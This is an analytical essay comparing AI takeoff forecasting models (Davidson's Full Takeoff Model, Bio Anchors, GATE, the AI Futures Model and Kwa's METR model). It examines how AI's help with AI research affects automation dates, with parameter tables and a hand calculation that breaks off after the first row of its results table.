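The comparison depends on the size of the change, and five orders of magnitude is a large one. If the effect is spread evenly, each order accounts for about 5.5 percentage points, so removing AI's help has about the same effect as raising the requirement by two orders. Many disagreements about the requirement are larger than that. For example, Cotra's short-horizon and medium-horizon anchors are 2.5 orders apart, so switching from one to the other changes the probability by more than assuming that AI will give no help before full automation.

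The training requirement also comes first in Davidson's own ranking of the inputs that affect how long the crossing takes, ahead of the effective FLOP gap. To rank them, Davidson moved each input from its conservative to its aggressive value while keeping the others at their best guesses. The ranking doesn't include the feedback itself, which isn't a single input that a user can raise or lower.

This kind of test can miss interactions between inputs. The external review, *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, asks for the average effect of each input across the possible values of the others, and the same for pairs of inputs. The effect of the feedback depends heavily on such interactions. With a low requirement, AI may have little time to help, but with a high requirement and a wide gap it may help for decades. The average delay across all simulations would therefore overstate how much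 the feedback affects the chance of full automation by 2036.

The probability also depends on how fast effective compute grows. In a criticism quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research considered the Bio Anchors forecast overconfident because it used single values for the rates at which computation becomes cheaper and algorithms improve. Davidson's Monte Carlo run varies the inputs behind both rates, but its best guess for algorithmic progress turned out to be much too low. A run with Crox's faster growth rates would raise the probability for 2036, but AI's help would save fewer years in most simulations.

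### Cotra's probabilities in 2020 and 2022

For comparison, the table shows Cotra's personal probabilities from before Davidson published the model. They are for transformative AI, which is easier to reach than full automation, and they also reflect considerations outside the Bio Anchors calculation.

| | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability by 2036 | 15% | 35% |
| Year with a 50% probability | About 2050 | About 2040 |

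Going from 15% to 35% roughly triples the odds. In 2022 Cotra also gave transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, the same as her earlier figure for 2036.

Like Bio Anchors, the 2020 estimate leaves out AI's help with research. The 2022 estimate includes that help in two ways.

Cotra originally pictured transformative AI as able to do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought that automating most of AI research would be enough, if it made progress many times faster. If developers are ten years away from an AI scientist when they get AI that speeds up their work tenfold, they need only about one more year. Cotra therefore treated the arrival of AI that can do AI research as almost equivalent to that of the AI scientist.

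Cotra also allowed for research speeding up before that point, because investors would spend more and because earlier systems might automate parts of AI research. She credited Shulman with raising this issue and Davidson with developing it, so her 2022 estimate isn't independent of the ideas behind the Full Takeoff Model.

The feedback accounts for only part of the increase of 20 percentage points. Cotra also became more confident that AI could be transformative without learning new skills as efficiently as people, and gave more weight to simply scaling up language models. She found too that she had underestimated how much computation a dollar could buy in 2020 by almost a factor of ten. At Bio Anchors' growth rate of about 2.3-fold a year, correcting this error alone brings the forecast forward by nearly three years. Cotra listed her reasons roughly in order of importance but did not say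 how many percentage points came from each.

The Bio Anchors calculation itself is more useful for estimating the effect of AI's help, because it uses almost the same distribution of training requirements as Davidson's Monte Carlo run. It gives about an 8% chance that some developer could afford to train transformative AI by 2030, and about a 17% chance by 2036. Davidson's model requires ten times as much effective compute for full automation as Bio Anchors does for transformative AI. At 2.3-fold annual growth, that tenfold increase takes a little under three years, so the matching Bio Anchors figure for full automation by 2036 is its chance of transformative AI by early 2033, or about 13%.

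Bio Anchors includes neither AI's help nor wake-up, and it contains the error about the price of computation. Davidson's model without AI's help but with wake-up should therefore give a probability somewhat above 13%, unless the other differences between the models cancel this out. A probability in that range is consistent with the estimates of 16% to 18% and makes the 11% from a uniform six-year delay look too low.

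### Running the model without AI's help

A programmer could replace these estimates with a direct measurement using Epoch AI's public code. The code reads the inputs and their correlations from a spreadsheet, and a single command starts the Monte Carlo run. According to its instructions, the code is unfinished and needs cleaning up.

The programmer would have to edit the model's core so that people keep doing all the hardware and software research however capable AI becomes. Wake-up would still have to depend on what AI can do, because otherwise human investment would slow too. Setting the effective FLOP gap close to zero wouldn't work instead, because that also delays wake-up.

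Both versions should use the same 10,000 sets of inputs. The programmer would save every set that passes the check on what AI can already do, then run it once with AI's help and once without. The difference between the two dates is the delay in that simulation. Counting the simulations that finish before 2036 in one version but not the other gives the feedback's share of the probability. This method doesn't assume that the delay is the same in every simulation or that it grows in proportion to the crossing.

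A third run could remove AI's effect on GDP as well, to separate that effect from AI's work in research. Repeating the comparison with the lower training requirements and with growth rates measured since 2023 would also be useful. Because the published versions have different medians, the run with AI's help would have to be redone in the same version of the code as the other runs.

With 10,000 simulations, random variation in the draws would usually change each probability by less than one percentage point. Current estimates of the probability without AI's help range from about 10% to 25%, so even one such comparison would narrow that range considerably.

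## What weakens the feedback

The estimated dates and probabilities without AI's help all start from Davidson's best guesses about the strength of the feedback. The table gives Davidson's full ranking of the inputs by how much they change the time between 20% and 100% automation. The last column gives the period when each input mainly affects the feedback, which is not part of Davidson's ranking.

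| Rank | Input | Best guess | Matters mainly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training requirement | 1e36 FLOP | Before full automation |
| 2 | Effective FLOP gap | 4 orders of magnitude | Before full automation |
| 3 | Duplication among researchers (lambda) | 0.7 | Before and after |
| 4 | Returns to software research (r) | 1.25 | Before and after |
| 5 | How much easier research is to automate than other work | Somewhat easier | Before full automation |
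| 6 | Substitution parameter (rho) | −0.5 | Before full automation |
| 7 | How far longer thinking can replace training | 1 to 3 orders of magnitude | Before full automation |

An input can rank high because the model is sensitive to it or because Davidson's range for it is wide. The list ranks inputs by their effect on the length of the crossing, which can differ from their effect on the date of full automation. For example, a narrower gap shortens the crossing but makes the date later. Delays in using AI are missing from the list because the model has no input for them.

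The training requirement and the gap mostly determine how long AI has to help with research, and most of the other inputs determine how much it helps in that time.

### Tasks that still need people

When AI does half of the tasks in research, research input at least doubles, because people move to the other half. Whether more copies of the AI increase it further depends on rho. The table shows the factor by which research input rises when AI does half of the tasks.

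| AI's work per task, relative to people's | No substitution | rho = −0.5 | rho = −0.2 | rho = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 times | 2 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 100 times | 2 | 6.6 | 12 | 20 |
| 10,000 times | 2 | 7.8 | 31 | 200 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 8 | 64 | No limit |

With the model's substitution parameter of −0.5, half-automated research can achieve at most four times as much as it could if extra work on AI's tasks couldn't make up for any shortage of work on the others.

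The evidence for −0.5 is thin, and Davidson describes it as only weakly relevant. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a later research note by Davidson, puts economists' estimates of rho between −1.2 and −0.15. With half of the tasks automated, those values imply a maximum increase of between 3.6 and about 200 times. The estimates measure how well labour and physical capital can replace each other, often in manufacturing. That may have little to do with whether plentiful code can make up for a shortage of good research ideas.

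Rho nevertheless ranks only sixth. One reason is that its value hardly matters while AI does only a few times as much work per task as people. Another is that moving people to the remaining tasks speeds up research by itself. In the toy calculation of the crossing, this alone makes progress from 20% to 100% automation 2.5 times as fast. That calculation leaves out diminishing returns, so a full simulation with no substitution would give a smaller speed-up, but some feedback would remain.

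### Moving staff and using new systems

The guaranteed doubling at 50% automation depends on people moving to the tasks that AI can't do. If they don't move, the amount of work on each remaining task stays the same. Research input then doesn't rise at all if AI does only as much on the automated tasks as people used to. With unlimited AI work and rho at −0.5, research input rises fourfold, instead of the eightfold it would if people moved.

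In the model, people move to other tasks as soon as AI automates theirs. Davidson considers this a serious simplification only if AI takes over entire jobs, because someone who loses part of a job can spend more time on the rest. According to a 2018 study by Erik Brynjolfsson that Davidson cites, machine learning could do some of the tasks in most occupations but all of the tasks in very few. The assumption fits AI research fairly well, because a researcher who no longer has to write code can spend more time planning experiments without changing jobs.

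*Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a critique that argues for later dates, is more pessimistic about workers in the wider economy. It cites research on telephone operators who lost their jobs to automation in the mid-20th century. A decade later, they were ten times as likely to be in lower-paying occupations as operators unaffected by automation. The displaced operators had to change occupations, so their experience is more relevant to AI's effect on GDP than to its effect on research.

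The review also argues that companies will replace people with AI that does slightly worse work. Its example is a bank trader who brings in $150,000 a year and is paid $100,000. An algorithm that brings in $140,000 and needs no salary is more profitable. Such a replacement wouldn't count as automation in the Full Takeoff Model, where AI takes over a task only when it can at least match people's output. But if a laboratory made such replacements to save money, its research output would less than double when it automated half of its work.

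Delays in using AI also weaken the feedback. The model leaves them out, and Davidson expects them to be short in AI research and chip production because these activities don't involve customers, who may distrust AI. Davidson still personally estimates that the crossing would take about 30% longer than in the simulations, partly because of delays in using AI and moving staff and partly because of other work the model omits, such as gathering data. That would add a year and a half to a five-year crossing.

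A fixed delay in using new systems weakens the feedback more as progress speeds up. In the median figures from the Monte Carlo run, algorithmic efficiency doubles every 2.4 years when full automation is five years away, so waiting three months to use a new system makes little difference. When full automation is one year away, efficiency doubles in 0.2 years, or about ten weeks, so researchers who wait three months would be using systems more than one doubling out of date.

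Davidson accounts for some of the delay by choosing a smaller effective FLOP gap. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an external reviewer doubts that this is a good substitute, because a smaller gap and a delay can both shorten the crossing but produce very different patterns of growth. For example, software progress can keep accelerating without limit only if the delay shrinks towards zero as AI advances. The reviewer finds this plausible but wants Davidson to argue for it or include delays in the model.

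### Whether research is easier to automate than other work

The feedback is stronger if research is easier to automate than most other jobs, which is an assumption of the model. Including the possibility that research is much easier to automate shortens the median crossing in the Monte Carlo run from about four years to about three.

Most of the speed-up comes from AI starting to help with research early. In the median figures, AI can do 20% of research tasks about a year and a half before it can do 20% of tasks in the economy, but it can do all research tasks only a few months before it can do all tasks in the economy. If research is harder to automate than the average task, AI may be able to do only 10% of research tasks by the time it can do 20% of tasks in the economy, so its help starts later.

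The external reviewer gives reasons for both possibilities. AI research seems hard because it takes deep understanding and creativity. But much of it is programming, and developers can generate unlimited training data for programming because computers can often check whether code works. Many research goals also have benchmarks that make progress easy to measure. The work involves little physical activity, and AI companies are in a better position than almost anyone to reorganise it around their own systems.

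These reasons are more convincing for software than for hardware, where testing materials and chip designs requires laboratory equipment. They also apply mainly to the parts of software research with quick, clear feedback. AI could therefore do a large share of research early and still take a long time to learn the rest, such as deciding which problems are worth working on.

### Duplicated research

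In the model, lambda accounts for researchers who duplicate each other's work. A lower lambda means more duplication, and the playground's best-guess value is 0.7.

*Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* argues for a much lower value of lambda. It points out that the playground cites a 2020 study of machine-learning research by Tamay Besiroglu, which estimates values from 0.02 to 0.13. For comparison, Besiroglu cites a survey of earlier estimates that puts the figure at about 0.2. When the review lowers lambda from 0.7 to 0.1 in the playground, with all other inputs unchanged, full automation moves from 2040 to 2045. A commenter who repeated the test found a delay of two years with the aggressive inputs and three years with the commenter's own inputs.

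A date of 2045 is almost as late as the playground's rough date of 2046 without AI's help. But a lower lambda also slows human research, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of AI's help.

The test probably also overstates the delay because it leaves r unchanged. The *Takeoff speeds report* explains that historical data determine only the product r × lambda. If researchers duplicated far more work than Davidson assumed and algorithms still improved as fast as they did, each unit of original research must have contributed more. Lowering lambda from 0.7 to 0.1 should therefore come with a sevenfold increase in r, which would leave the long-run pace of progress from steadily growing research unchanged.

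Even with this correction, a low lambda weakens the effect of a burst of automation. If yearly research input doubles overnight, progress at first becomes 2^lambda times as fast, whatever r is. The next table applies this formula to the twofold and eightfold increases, the limits for half-automated research at rho = −0.5.

| Lambda | Speed of progress after a twofold increase | Speed after an eightfold increase |
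|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 8 times |
| 0.7 | 1.6 times | 4.3 times |
| 0.4 | 1.3 times | 2.3 times |
| 0.1 | 1.07 times | 1.2 times |

At 0.1, AI could do half of all research and the speedup would be barely noticeable at first. But at that value, a thousand researchers would achieve only twice as much in a year as one, compared with about 126 times as much at 0.7. The estimates may be reasonable for small changes in the number of researchers, but they are hard to believe over a range this wide.

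The review also gives reasons to expect unusually heavy duplication in AI. Competing companies work on the same inventions in secret, the United States and China run partly separate programmes, and investors who don't understand the technology fund hopeless projects. The commenter replied that the same is true of many other industries. The reviewer largely accepted this, but still argued that excitement about AI attracts more uninformed investors than usual. The commenter conceded that point but doubted that it would change the forecast dates much.

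Companies and governments spend far less on research than on physical capital, which may also be a sign of duplication, with additional researchers mostly repeating each other's work. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* gives this as one possible explanation and adds another, that much of the benefit of research goes to people who didn't pay for it. Since either could explain the low spending, it doesn't help much in choosing lambda.

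A more basic objection is that lambda may be the wrong correction for AI's help. If AI takes over the programming and every researcher works twice as fast, no extra researchers have been added who might duplicate work, but the model still applies lambda to the whole increase. It also treats AI that thinks ten times as fast like ten times as many workers. Setting other bottlenecks aside, a lambda of 0.7 reduces this tenfold gain to a fivefold one.

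Copies of an AI system might avoid duplicating each other's work because they can almost instantly share what they learn, but identical copies could all have the same ideas. The amount of duplication depends on how well developers organise the copies, and data on human researchers are a poor guide to that.

### Returns to software research

The model's value for r is 1.25, half of the 2.5 that Davidson calculated from ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Using 2.5 would bring full automation forward by about three years. The Monte Carlo run draws values of r between 0.8 and 5.

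Only part of the three years comes from the feedback, because higher returns also make human research more productive. If cumulative research grows by 25% a year without help from AI, algorithmic efficiency grows by 31% a year at r = 1.25 and by 62.5% at r = 2.5, so the feedback adds to a faster starting pace when returns are higher.

One reason Davidson gives for halving the figure is that progress is expected to be slower on a goal that nobody has reached. Another is that people are more likely to measure progress in areas where it is fast. But the *Takeoff speeds report* also mentions that some new algorithms save more computation in large training runs than in small ones, which is a reason not to halve the figure.

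The external reviewer works out how large this effect could be. In a 2021 study, Jasha Droppo and Oguz Elibol compared LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, with transformers, the kind behind modern language models. The two performed equally well when trained with about 3.5e18 FLOP. With more computation, transformers improved faster, and the reviewer derives the relation

LSTM computation / 3.5e18 = (transformer computation / 3.5e18)^1.18

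for equal performance. Under this formula, an LSTM needs about ten times as much computation as a transformer trained with 1e24 FLOP, but about 1,400 times as much as one trained with 1e36. A researcher who measured the benefit of transformers at the smaller size would underestimate it at the larger size by a factor of about 150.

If other improvements behave the same way, r is much too low for very large training runs. However, the calculation extrapolates a trend by many orders of magnitude and covers only one design change. It is a good reason to doubt that the ImageNet figure needs halving, but not to trust any particular higher value.

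Other estimates of growth in research input could instead lower r. Davidson's figure of 2.5 assumes that research input grew by 20% a year, an estimate for computer vision based on the number of people publishing papers, adjusted for salaries. The same method gives 36% for language processing and 42% for research on graphs. Combining those rates with the ImageNet progress would give an r of about 1.4 or 1.2, close to the model's value even without halving. These calculations mix data from different fields, but they show how much r depends on a rough count of authors.

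Faster recent progress doesn't settle the value of r either. At r = 1.25, the threefold yearly improvement in Crox's update implies that cumulative research is growing by about 88% a year. At r = 2.5, it would need to grow by only 44% a year to explain the same progress. AI's contribution to research would bring larger gains at the higher r, so forecasters who agree about recent progress can still disagree about the feedback.

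After full automation, r also determines whether software progress can accelerate with a fixed number of chips. It can if r > 1 or, with duplication included, if r × lambda > 1. The historical data determine that product, so changing lambda doesn't affect whether the condition is met once r is adjusted to match. With Davidson's halved estimate, the product is 1.25, not far above the threshold.

### Experiments and computing power

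AI researchers test most of their ideas by training and running AI systems. In the Full Takeoff Model, the physical computation available for these experiments therefore limits software research, no matter how much work AI does.

This limit is one of the main objections to the idea of a software singularity, also called a software intelligence explosion. Forethought analyses it with the formula

Y = [a × K^rho + (1−a) × L^rho]^(1/rho)

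Y is the speed of software progress, K is the computing power for experiments, L is the amount of cognitive work, and a is the weight of experiments. Here rho describes how well cognitive work can replace computing power, not how well one cognitive task can replace another. The table shows the effect of adding cognitive work when a is 0.5 and the number of chips stays the same.

| Increase in cognitive work | No substitution | rho = −0.5 | rho = −0.2 | rho = 0 |
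|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 10 times | 1 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 1 | 3.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000 times | 1 | 4.0 | 20 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 4 | 32 | No limit |

Before full automation, when AI might double or triple cognitive work, it makes little difference where rho falls between −0.5 and 0. The weight of experiments matters more. With rho close to 0, doubling cognitive work makes progress about 1.6 times as fast if that weight is 30%, but only about 1.2 times as fast if it is 70%. Companies also keep buying chips during this period, so the number of experiments can grow along with cognitive work.

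After full automation, rho becomes crucial because cognitive work could increase by many orders of magnitude within months. Epoch AI argued that a software explosion might soon run out of computing power, using an estimate for American manufacturing that corresponds to a rho of about −0.4. At that value, progress would be only about six times as fast even with unlimited cognitive work.

In the Forethought note, Davidson replies that such estimates are a poor guide to AI research. Economists usually measure what happens when the ratio of labour to capital changes by about a factor of two, and nobody has tested the formula over the enormous changes that full automation would bring. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to 0. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that this is because people eventually invent ways of working that suit the new mix of labour and capital. AI researchers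 that think quickly might do this in days or weeks instead of years.

The economic estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them more able. In a survey Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its typical one. The median answer was six times. These guesses are few, but they suggest that researchers with better judgement can get more out of the same chips, for example by choosing more informative experiments and stopping unpromising ones early.

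Davidson finds it implausible that unlimited cognitive work of the highest quality would speed up software progress less than tenfold, which rules out values of rho below about −0.3. The note concludes that rho is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and claims that values in this range give similar results until cognitive work has grown by more than three orders of magnitude. This somewhat overstates the similarity, since the table shows that a thousandfold increase in cognitive work makes progress 10 times as fast if rho is −0.2 and 32 times as fast if rho is 0.

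Better algorithms can also make the experiments themselves cheaper. If training a system of a given ability takes half as much computation, researchers can run twice as many experiments on such systems. But this may not help if they have to test their ideas on systems nearly as large as the best ones. Suppose a useful experiment takes 1% of the computation of the largest training run. The number of experiments a company can run is then

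100 × computing power for experiments / computing power for the largest training run

If the company uses a third as much computation for experiments as for the largest run, it can do about 33 experiments. Better algorithms don't change this number, because they benefit the experiments and the largest run equally.

Davidson answers that the number of near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past decade, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. In the forum discussion of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, however, one participant concedes that the objection is harder to dismiss when it concerns near-frontier experiments. A critic had argued from the huge growth in computing power for research, but the number of these experiments has not grown in the same way.

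Some researchers have assumed a degree of substitution. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), for example, uses a rho of 0 in its main model. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure it with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1−rho), from how much more computing power per employee the companies used as chips became cheaper relative to wages. An elasticity of 0 means no substitution. A rho of −0.5 corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.67, and a rho of 0 corresponds to an elasticity of 1. If the elasticity is above 1, a shortage of computing power sets no upper limit on progress.

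| What researchers need besides cognitive work | Estimated elasticity | Implication |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 2.58 | Cognitive work can readily replace it |
| Near-frontier experiments | −0.10 | Cognitive work can't replace them |

The model does not allow an elasticity below 0, but the second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. The two results therefore imply opposite answers, although they come from the same 27 yearly observations.

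Much of the conflict may come from a single assumption about the data. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for how much computation each company spent on research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company spent on training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. Companies therefore appear never to have changed that number, even when such experiments became far more expensive, as would happen if there were no substitution at all. The estimate for computing power has a related problem, because companies enlarged their training runs for many reasons and the estimate may wrongly include this growth as a decision to replace researchers with chips.

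Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate for experiments could be badly wrong. Neither figure is good enough to replace Davidson's guess, but either would have large consequences if correct. If the elasticity is below 1, a software explosion could happen only if ideas became easier to find as algorithms improved, in which case even a constant number of human researchers could cause one. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible. An elasticity close to 0 would also weaken the feedback long before full automation, because AI's cognitive work would add almost nothing until companies could run more near-frontier experiments.

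Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware. This estimate already accounts for limits on experiments.

Training time is another obstacle that matters mainly after full automation. Eth and Davidson note that each new generation of AI could take months to train, which they expect to slow progress but not necessarily prevent an explosion. If a training run takes three months, a company that trains one generation at a time can produce at most four a year. Meanwhile, it could use better algorithms to run more copies of its existing systems.

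## The same feedback in later simulations

Several later simulations build on Davidson's approach. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models the economy in more detail than the Full Takeoff Model, which Epoch AI had coded two years earlier. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, released its AI Futures Model in December 2025 and updated its forecasts during 2026. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa condensed that model into a much smaller one in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*.

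In all three, AI that can do part of the work helps bring about AI that can do more of it, but the work is different in each.

| Model | What AI's work speeds up | Substitution between tasks (rho) | End point | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GATE | Production, which pays for chips and research | −0.65 | All work in the economy | 2034 |
| AI Futures Model | Coding, then the choice and interpretation of experiments | −2 (coding) | Coding, followed by later milestones | Mid-2028 or slightly earlier (Daniel Kokotajlo's median for coding) |
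| Kwa's model | AI software research | None | 99% of AI research | Late 2032 |

### GATE: AI pays for research but doesn't do it

GATE simulates a planner who divides the world's output each year between consumption, ordinary capital, AI chips, hardware research and software research. The planner aims to give households the most benefit from consumption over time. Chips and research increase effective compute, which lets AI do more tasks. This raises output, and the planner can invest part of the increase in more chips and research.

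This is the output loop from the Full Takeoff Model. The research feedback is missing, as the equation for software in the technical paper, also called *GATE* (2025), makes clear:

growth rate of software efficiency = θ · S^(−φ) · I^λ

S is software efficiency and I is annual spending on software research. The constant θ fits the equation to current growth, φ sets how much harder progress becomes as software improves, and λ sets how much extra spending helps. The paper uses money as the input to avoid tracking human and AI labour separately, and argues that this makes more sense as AI takes over parts of research. A research budget can pay for either people or AI, but in this equation a dollar buys the same amount of research whether AI can do none of a researcher's tasks or nearly all of them.

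Extra money also does little to speed up software progress. The default value of λ is 0.14, which combines an estimate of 0.4 from the chess program Stockfish with an allowance for rising prices. If AI doubled the world's output and the planner kept spending the same share on software research, software would improve only 2^0.14 ≈ 1.1 times as fast. A tenfold budget would make it improve 1.4 times as fast. Most of the benefit of higher output therefore has to come through chips, whose cost rises steeply if the planner tries to expand the stock quickly.

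In GATE, bottlenecks between tasks affect output, but they affect research only through its budget. With the default rho of −0.65, unlimited AI work on half of all tasks can multiply the economy's total labour input by at most 5.8, compared with eight at Davidson's −0.5. This assumes that displaced workers move to the other tasks. Users can instead assume that they never work again.

By default, the planner knows that AI will eventually be able to do everything, so it invests long before AI brings in much revenue. With the default inputs, the planner immediately spends 20% of world output on AI, or nearly $20 trillion a year, which Epoch AI itself calls unrealistic. The output loop can't explain this initial spending, because AI hasn't yet raised output.

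With median inputs, GATE reaches full automation in 2034, according to the AI Futures Project. That is six years earlier than in the original playground, although GATE's training requirement is about three times as high. The planner's early spending probably explains much of the difference. Epoch AI gave no date in its announcement, but reported that the world could accumulate enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades, even with modest returns to research. Epoch AI warns in the model's documentation that such results depend on the chosen assumptions and aren't its own forecasts.

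Switching off the output loop would be harder in GATE than in Davidson's model. If AI could never do more than the 10% of tasks it starts with, the planner would have little reason to invest, and the result would mostly show the effect of lost investment. A fair test would keep the planner's original spending plan and remove only the extra output from partial automation. Epoch AI's announcement doesn't include this test.

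### The AI Futures Model: coding first, then research judgement

The AI Futures Model includes the research feedback but not the output loop. It covers AI's work on software and leaves out automated chip research, automated chip production and AI's effect on GDP. Computing power and human staff grow on schedules fixed in advance.

The model also replaces biological anchors with evidence from AI systems. METR measures a system's time horizon, which is the length of coding task it can complete, based on how long a skilled person would take. The AI Futures Project extrapolated the trend in time horizons to estimate how much effective compute AI would need to take over all coding at a leading company.

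AI then speeds up research in several steps:

1. People and AI share the coding tasks. The substitution parameter is −2, so extra work on one task makes up for very little of a shortage on another.
2. The model takes roughly the square root of the total, because many programmers working in parallel achieve less than one programmer working many times as fast.
3. It combines this coding work with computing power for experiments. The two are partial substitutes, with a rho of about −0.15.
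4. It multiplies the result by "research taste", the ability to choose good research directions and experiments and learn from them. AI gradually replaces the researchers whose judgement it exceeds.
5. The resulting research improves software efficiency, with diminishing returns.

The first two steps greatly reduce the benefit of partial automation. If AI does half of the coding, total coding work rises by a factor of 2 to 2.8, depending on how much AI work is available. Taking the square root reduces this to a factor of 1.4 to 1.7. The shortage of computing power for experiments further reduces the effect on research. In Davidson's model, by comparison, automating half of the research tasks raises research input by a factor of 2 to 8.

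The closest published comparison to a run without the feedback is with the AI Futures Project's earlier model, from April 2025. Its middle settings gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder, a somewhat more demanding milestone than automating a company's coding. The new model's middle settings give December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of these five years to a smaller effect of AI on research before that milestone, and about one year each to updated inputs, slower growth in computing power and staff, and the addition of experiments to the model.

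The effect is smaller partly because the earlier model ignored diminishing returns, so a permanent doubling of research speed made software efficiency grow twice as fast forever. It also overestimated how much AI would help at intermediate levels of ability, partly because of a programming error. The two years measure how much the group reduced the effect of AI's help, not how much of that help remains in the new model.

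The shape of the time-horizon trend affects the forecast more than this correction does. Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, expects each doubling of the time horizon to be easier than the last. Under the original settings, replacing this assumption with steady exponential growth moved the date for automated coding from 2029 to 2034. When METR varied the same input, it found dates from 2028 to 2049.

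In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and co-author Eli Lifland's moved earlier by a similar amount. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecasts slightly earlier again and expressed somewhat more confidence in them.

### Kwa's model

Kwa found the AI Futures Model too complex to understand easily and too sensitive to the time-horizon trend. The simpler version took about 15 hours to build and write up, and has 8 inputs instead of 33. It consists of two equations. The first gives the rate at which software improves:

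S′ = (L/(1−f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

- S is software efficiency, and S′ is its increase per year.
- L is the number of human researchers.
- f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do.
- C is computing power.
- α and ζ set how much extra labour and extra computing power speed up research.
- β sets how much harder research becomes as software improves.

The term L/(1−f) is the work people do on each remaining task. Kwa assumes that the tasks AI does never slow research down, and that extra AI work on them can't make up for a shortage elsewhere. Automation therefore gives a speed-up of only 1/(1−f), the lower limit in Davidson's model, and in Kwa's model this speed-up applies only to labour.

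The second equation is a logistic, or S-shaped, curve that gives AI's share of the tasks:

f = 1 / (1 + e^(−v · (ln(C·S) − ln E)))

C·S is effective compute, and E is the level of effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks. The parameter v sets how fast automation rises with effective compute, which must grow by a factor of e^(1/v) to raise f, the share of tasks AI can do, from 50% to 73%. At high levels of automation, each doubling of effective compute automates about the same fraction of the tasks that humans still do. The share approaches 100% but never reaches it, so Kwa forecasts the date of 99% automation.

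| Input | Range | Middle |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | 5-fold a year | 5-fold |
| AI's share of tasks in January 2026 (f) | 25–50% | 37.5% |
| Slowness of automation (1/v) | 1.5–4.2 | 2.85 |
| Labour's share of research, α/(α+ζ) | 12–35% | 23.5% |
| Combined returns to labour and computing power, α+ζ | 0.8–1 | 0.9 |
| Difficulty of further progress (β) | 0.3–1 | 0.65 |
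| Human researchers (L) | Double every year until 2029, then grow 10% a year | – |
| Computing power (C) | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more slowly: 2-fold in 2030, falling to 1.25-fold by 2058 | – |

Kwa describes these values as educated guesses drawn from other forecasting models and conversations. The starting value of f implies that AI already makes research labour 1.33 to 2 times as productive, which is a disputed estimate. Kwa also wanted to test the model on earlier data, but AI did too little research before 2025 for such a test to be very informative about the feedback.

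Kwa ran the model many times, drawing the inputs independently. The median date for 99% automation is late 2032 in the summary of the results but mid-2032 later in the text. By 2035, AI research output is 300 to 3,000 times its starting level, and software efficiency increases by a factor of between 1,000 and 10 million in most runs.

The slowness of automation and the difficulty of further progress have the largest effects on the date. According to METR, the median moves into 2036 only if 1/v is above 3.6, meaning effective compute has to grow more than 37-fold to raise f from 50% to 73%. Raising β to 0.9 gives a date of 2034. Kwa concludes that a date after 2036 would require both slow automation and steep diminishing returns, and that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

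The first part of this conclusion is too strong. Kwa's range for 1/v extends to 4.2, past the 3.6 at which slow automation alone is enough. With 1/v at 4.2 and the other inputs in the middle of their ranges, the equations give a date of early 2038.

### Running Kwa's model with the loop switched off

METR's note doesn't include a run without the feedback, but the model is small enough to work out by hand. The calculation below is original and isn't a METR result. It compares two runs with every input in the middle of its range:

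- Loop on: rising automation speeds up research, as in Kwa's model.
- Loop off: f stays at 37.5% in the research equation, so further automation doesn't speed up research. The logistic curve still shows what share of tasks AI could do.

**Distance.** Going from 37.5% to 99% on the logistic curve requires ln(C·S) to rise by

[ln(0.99/0.01) − ln(0.375/0.625)] × 2.85 = (4.595 + 0.511) × 2.85 ≈ 14.55

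Effective compute therefore has to grow by a factor of e^14.55, or about 2.1 million.

**Research.** The middle values give α = 0.21 and ζ = 0.69. If L, C and S all equal 1 in January 2026, research output relative to that month is

R = L^0.21 · C^0.69 · (0.625/(1−f))^0.21

The last factor is the feedback, and it stays at 1 when the loop is off. Fivefold yearly growth is a continuous rate of ln 5, or 161%. The equation for S′ then simplifies to

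yearly increase in S^0.65 = 0.65 × ln 5 × R = 1.046 × R

In the first year, 2026, the number of researchers doubles and computing power grows 2.6-fold. With the loop off, R rises from 1 to 2^0.21 × 2.6^0.69 ≈ 2.24 and averages 1.54 over the year. S^0.65 therefore rises from 1 to about 2.61, making software 4.4 times as efficient. With the loop on, f reaches 59% by January 2027, when the feedback factor is (0.625/0.41)^0.21 ≈ 1.09. R averages 1.62 over the year, and software becomes 4.6 times as efficient.

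Repeating these steps, with continuous growth within each year, gives the following results.

| Start of year | Computing power | Software efficiency, loop on | AI's share of tasks, loop on | Software efficiency, loop off | AI's share of tasks, loop off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 | 1 | 37.5% | 1 | 37.5% |
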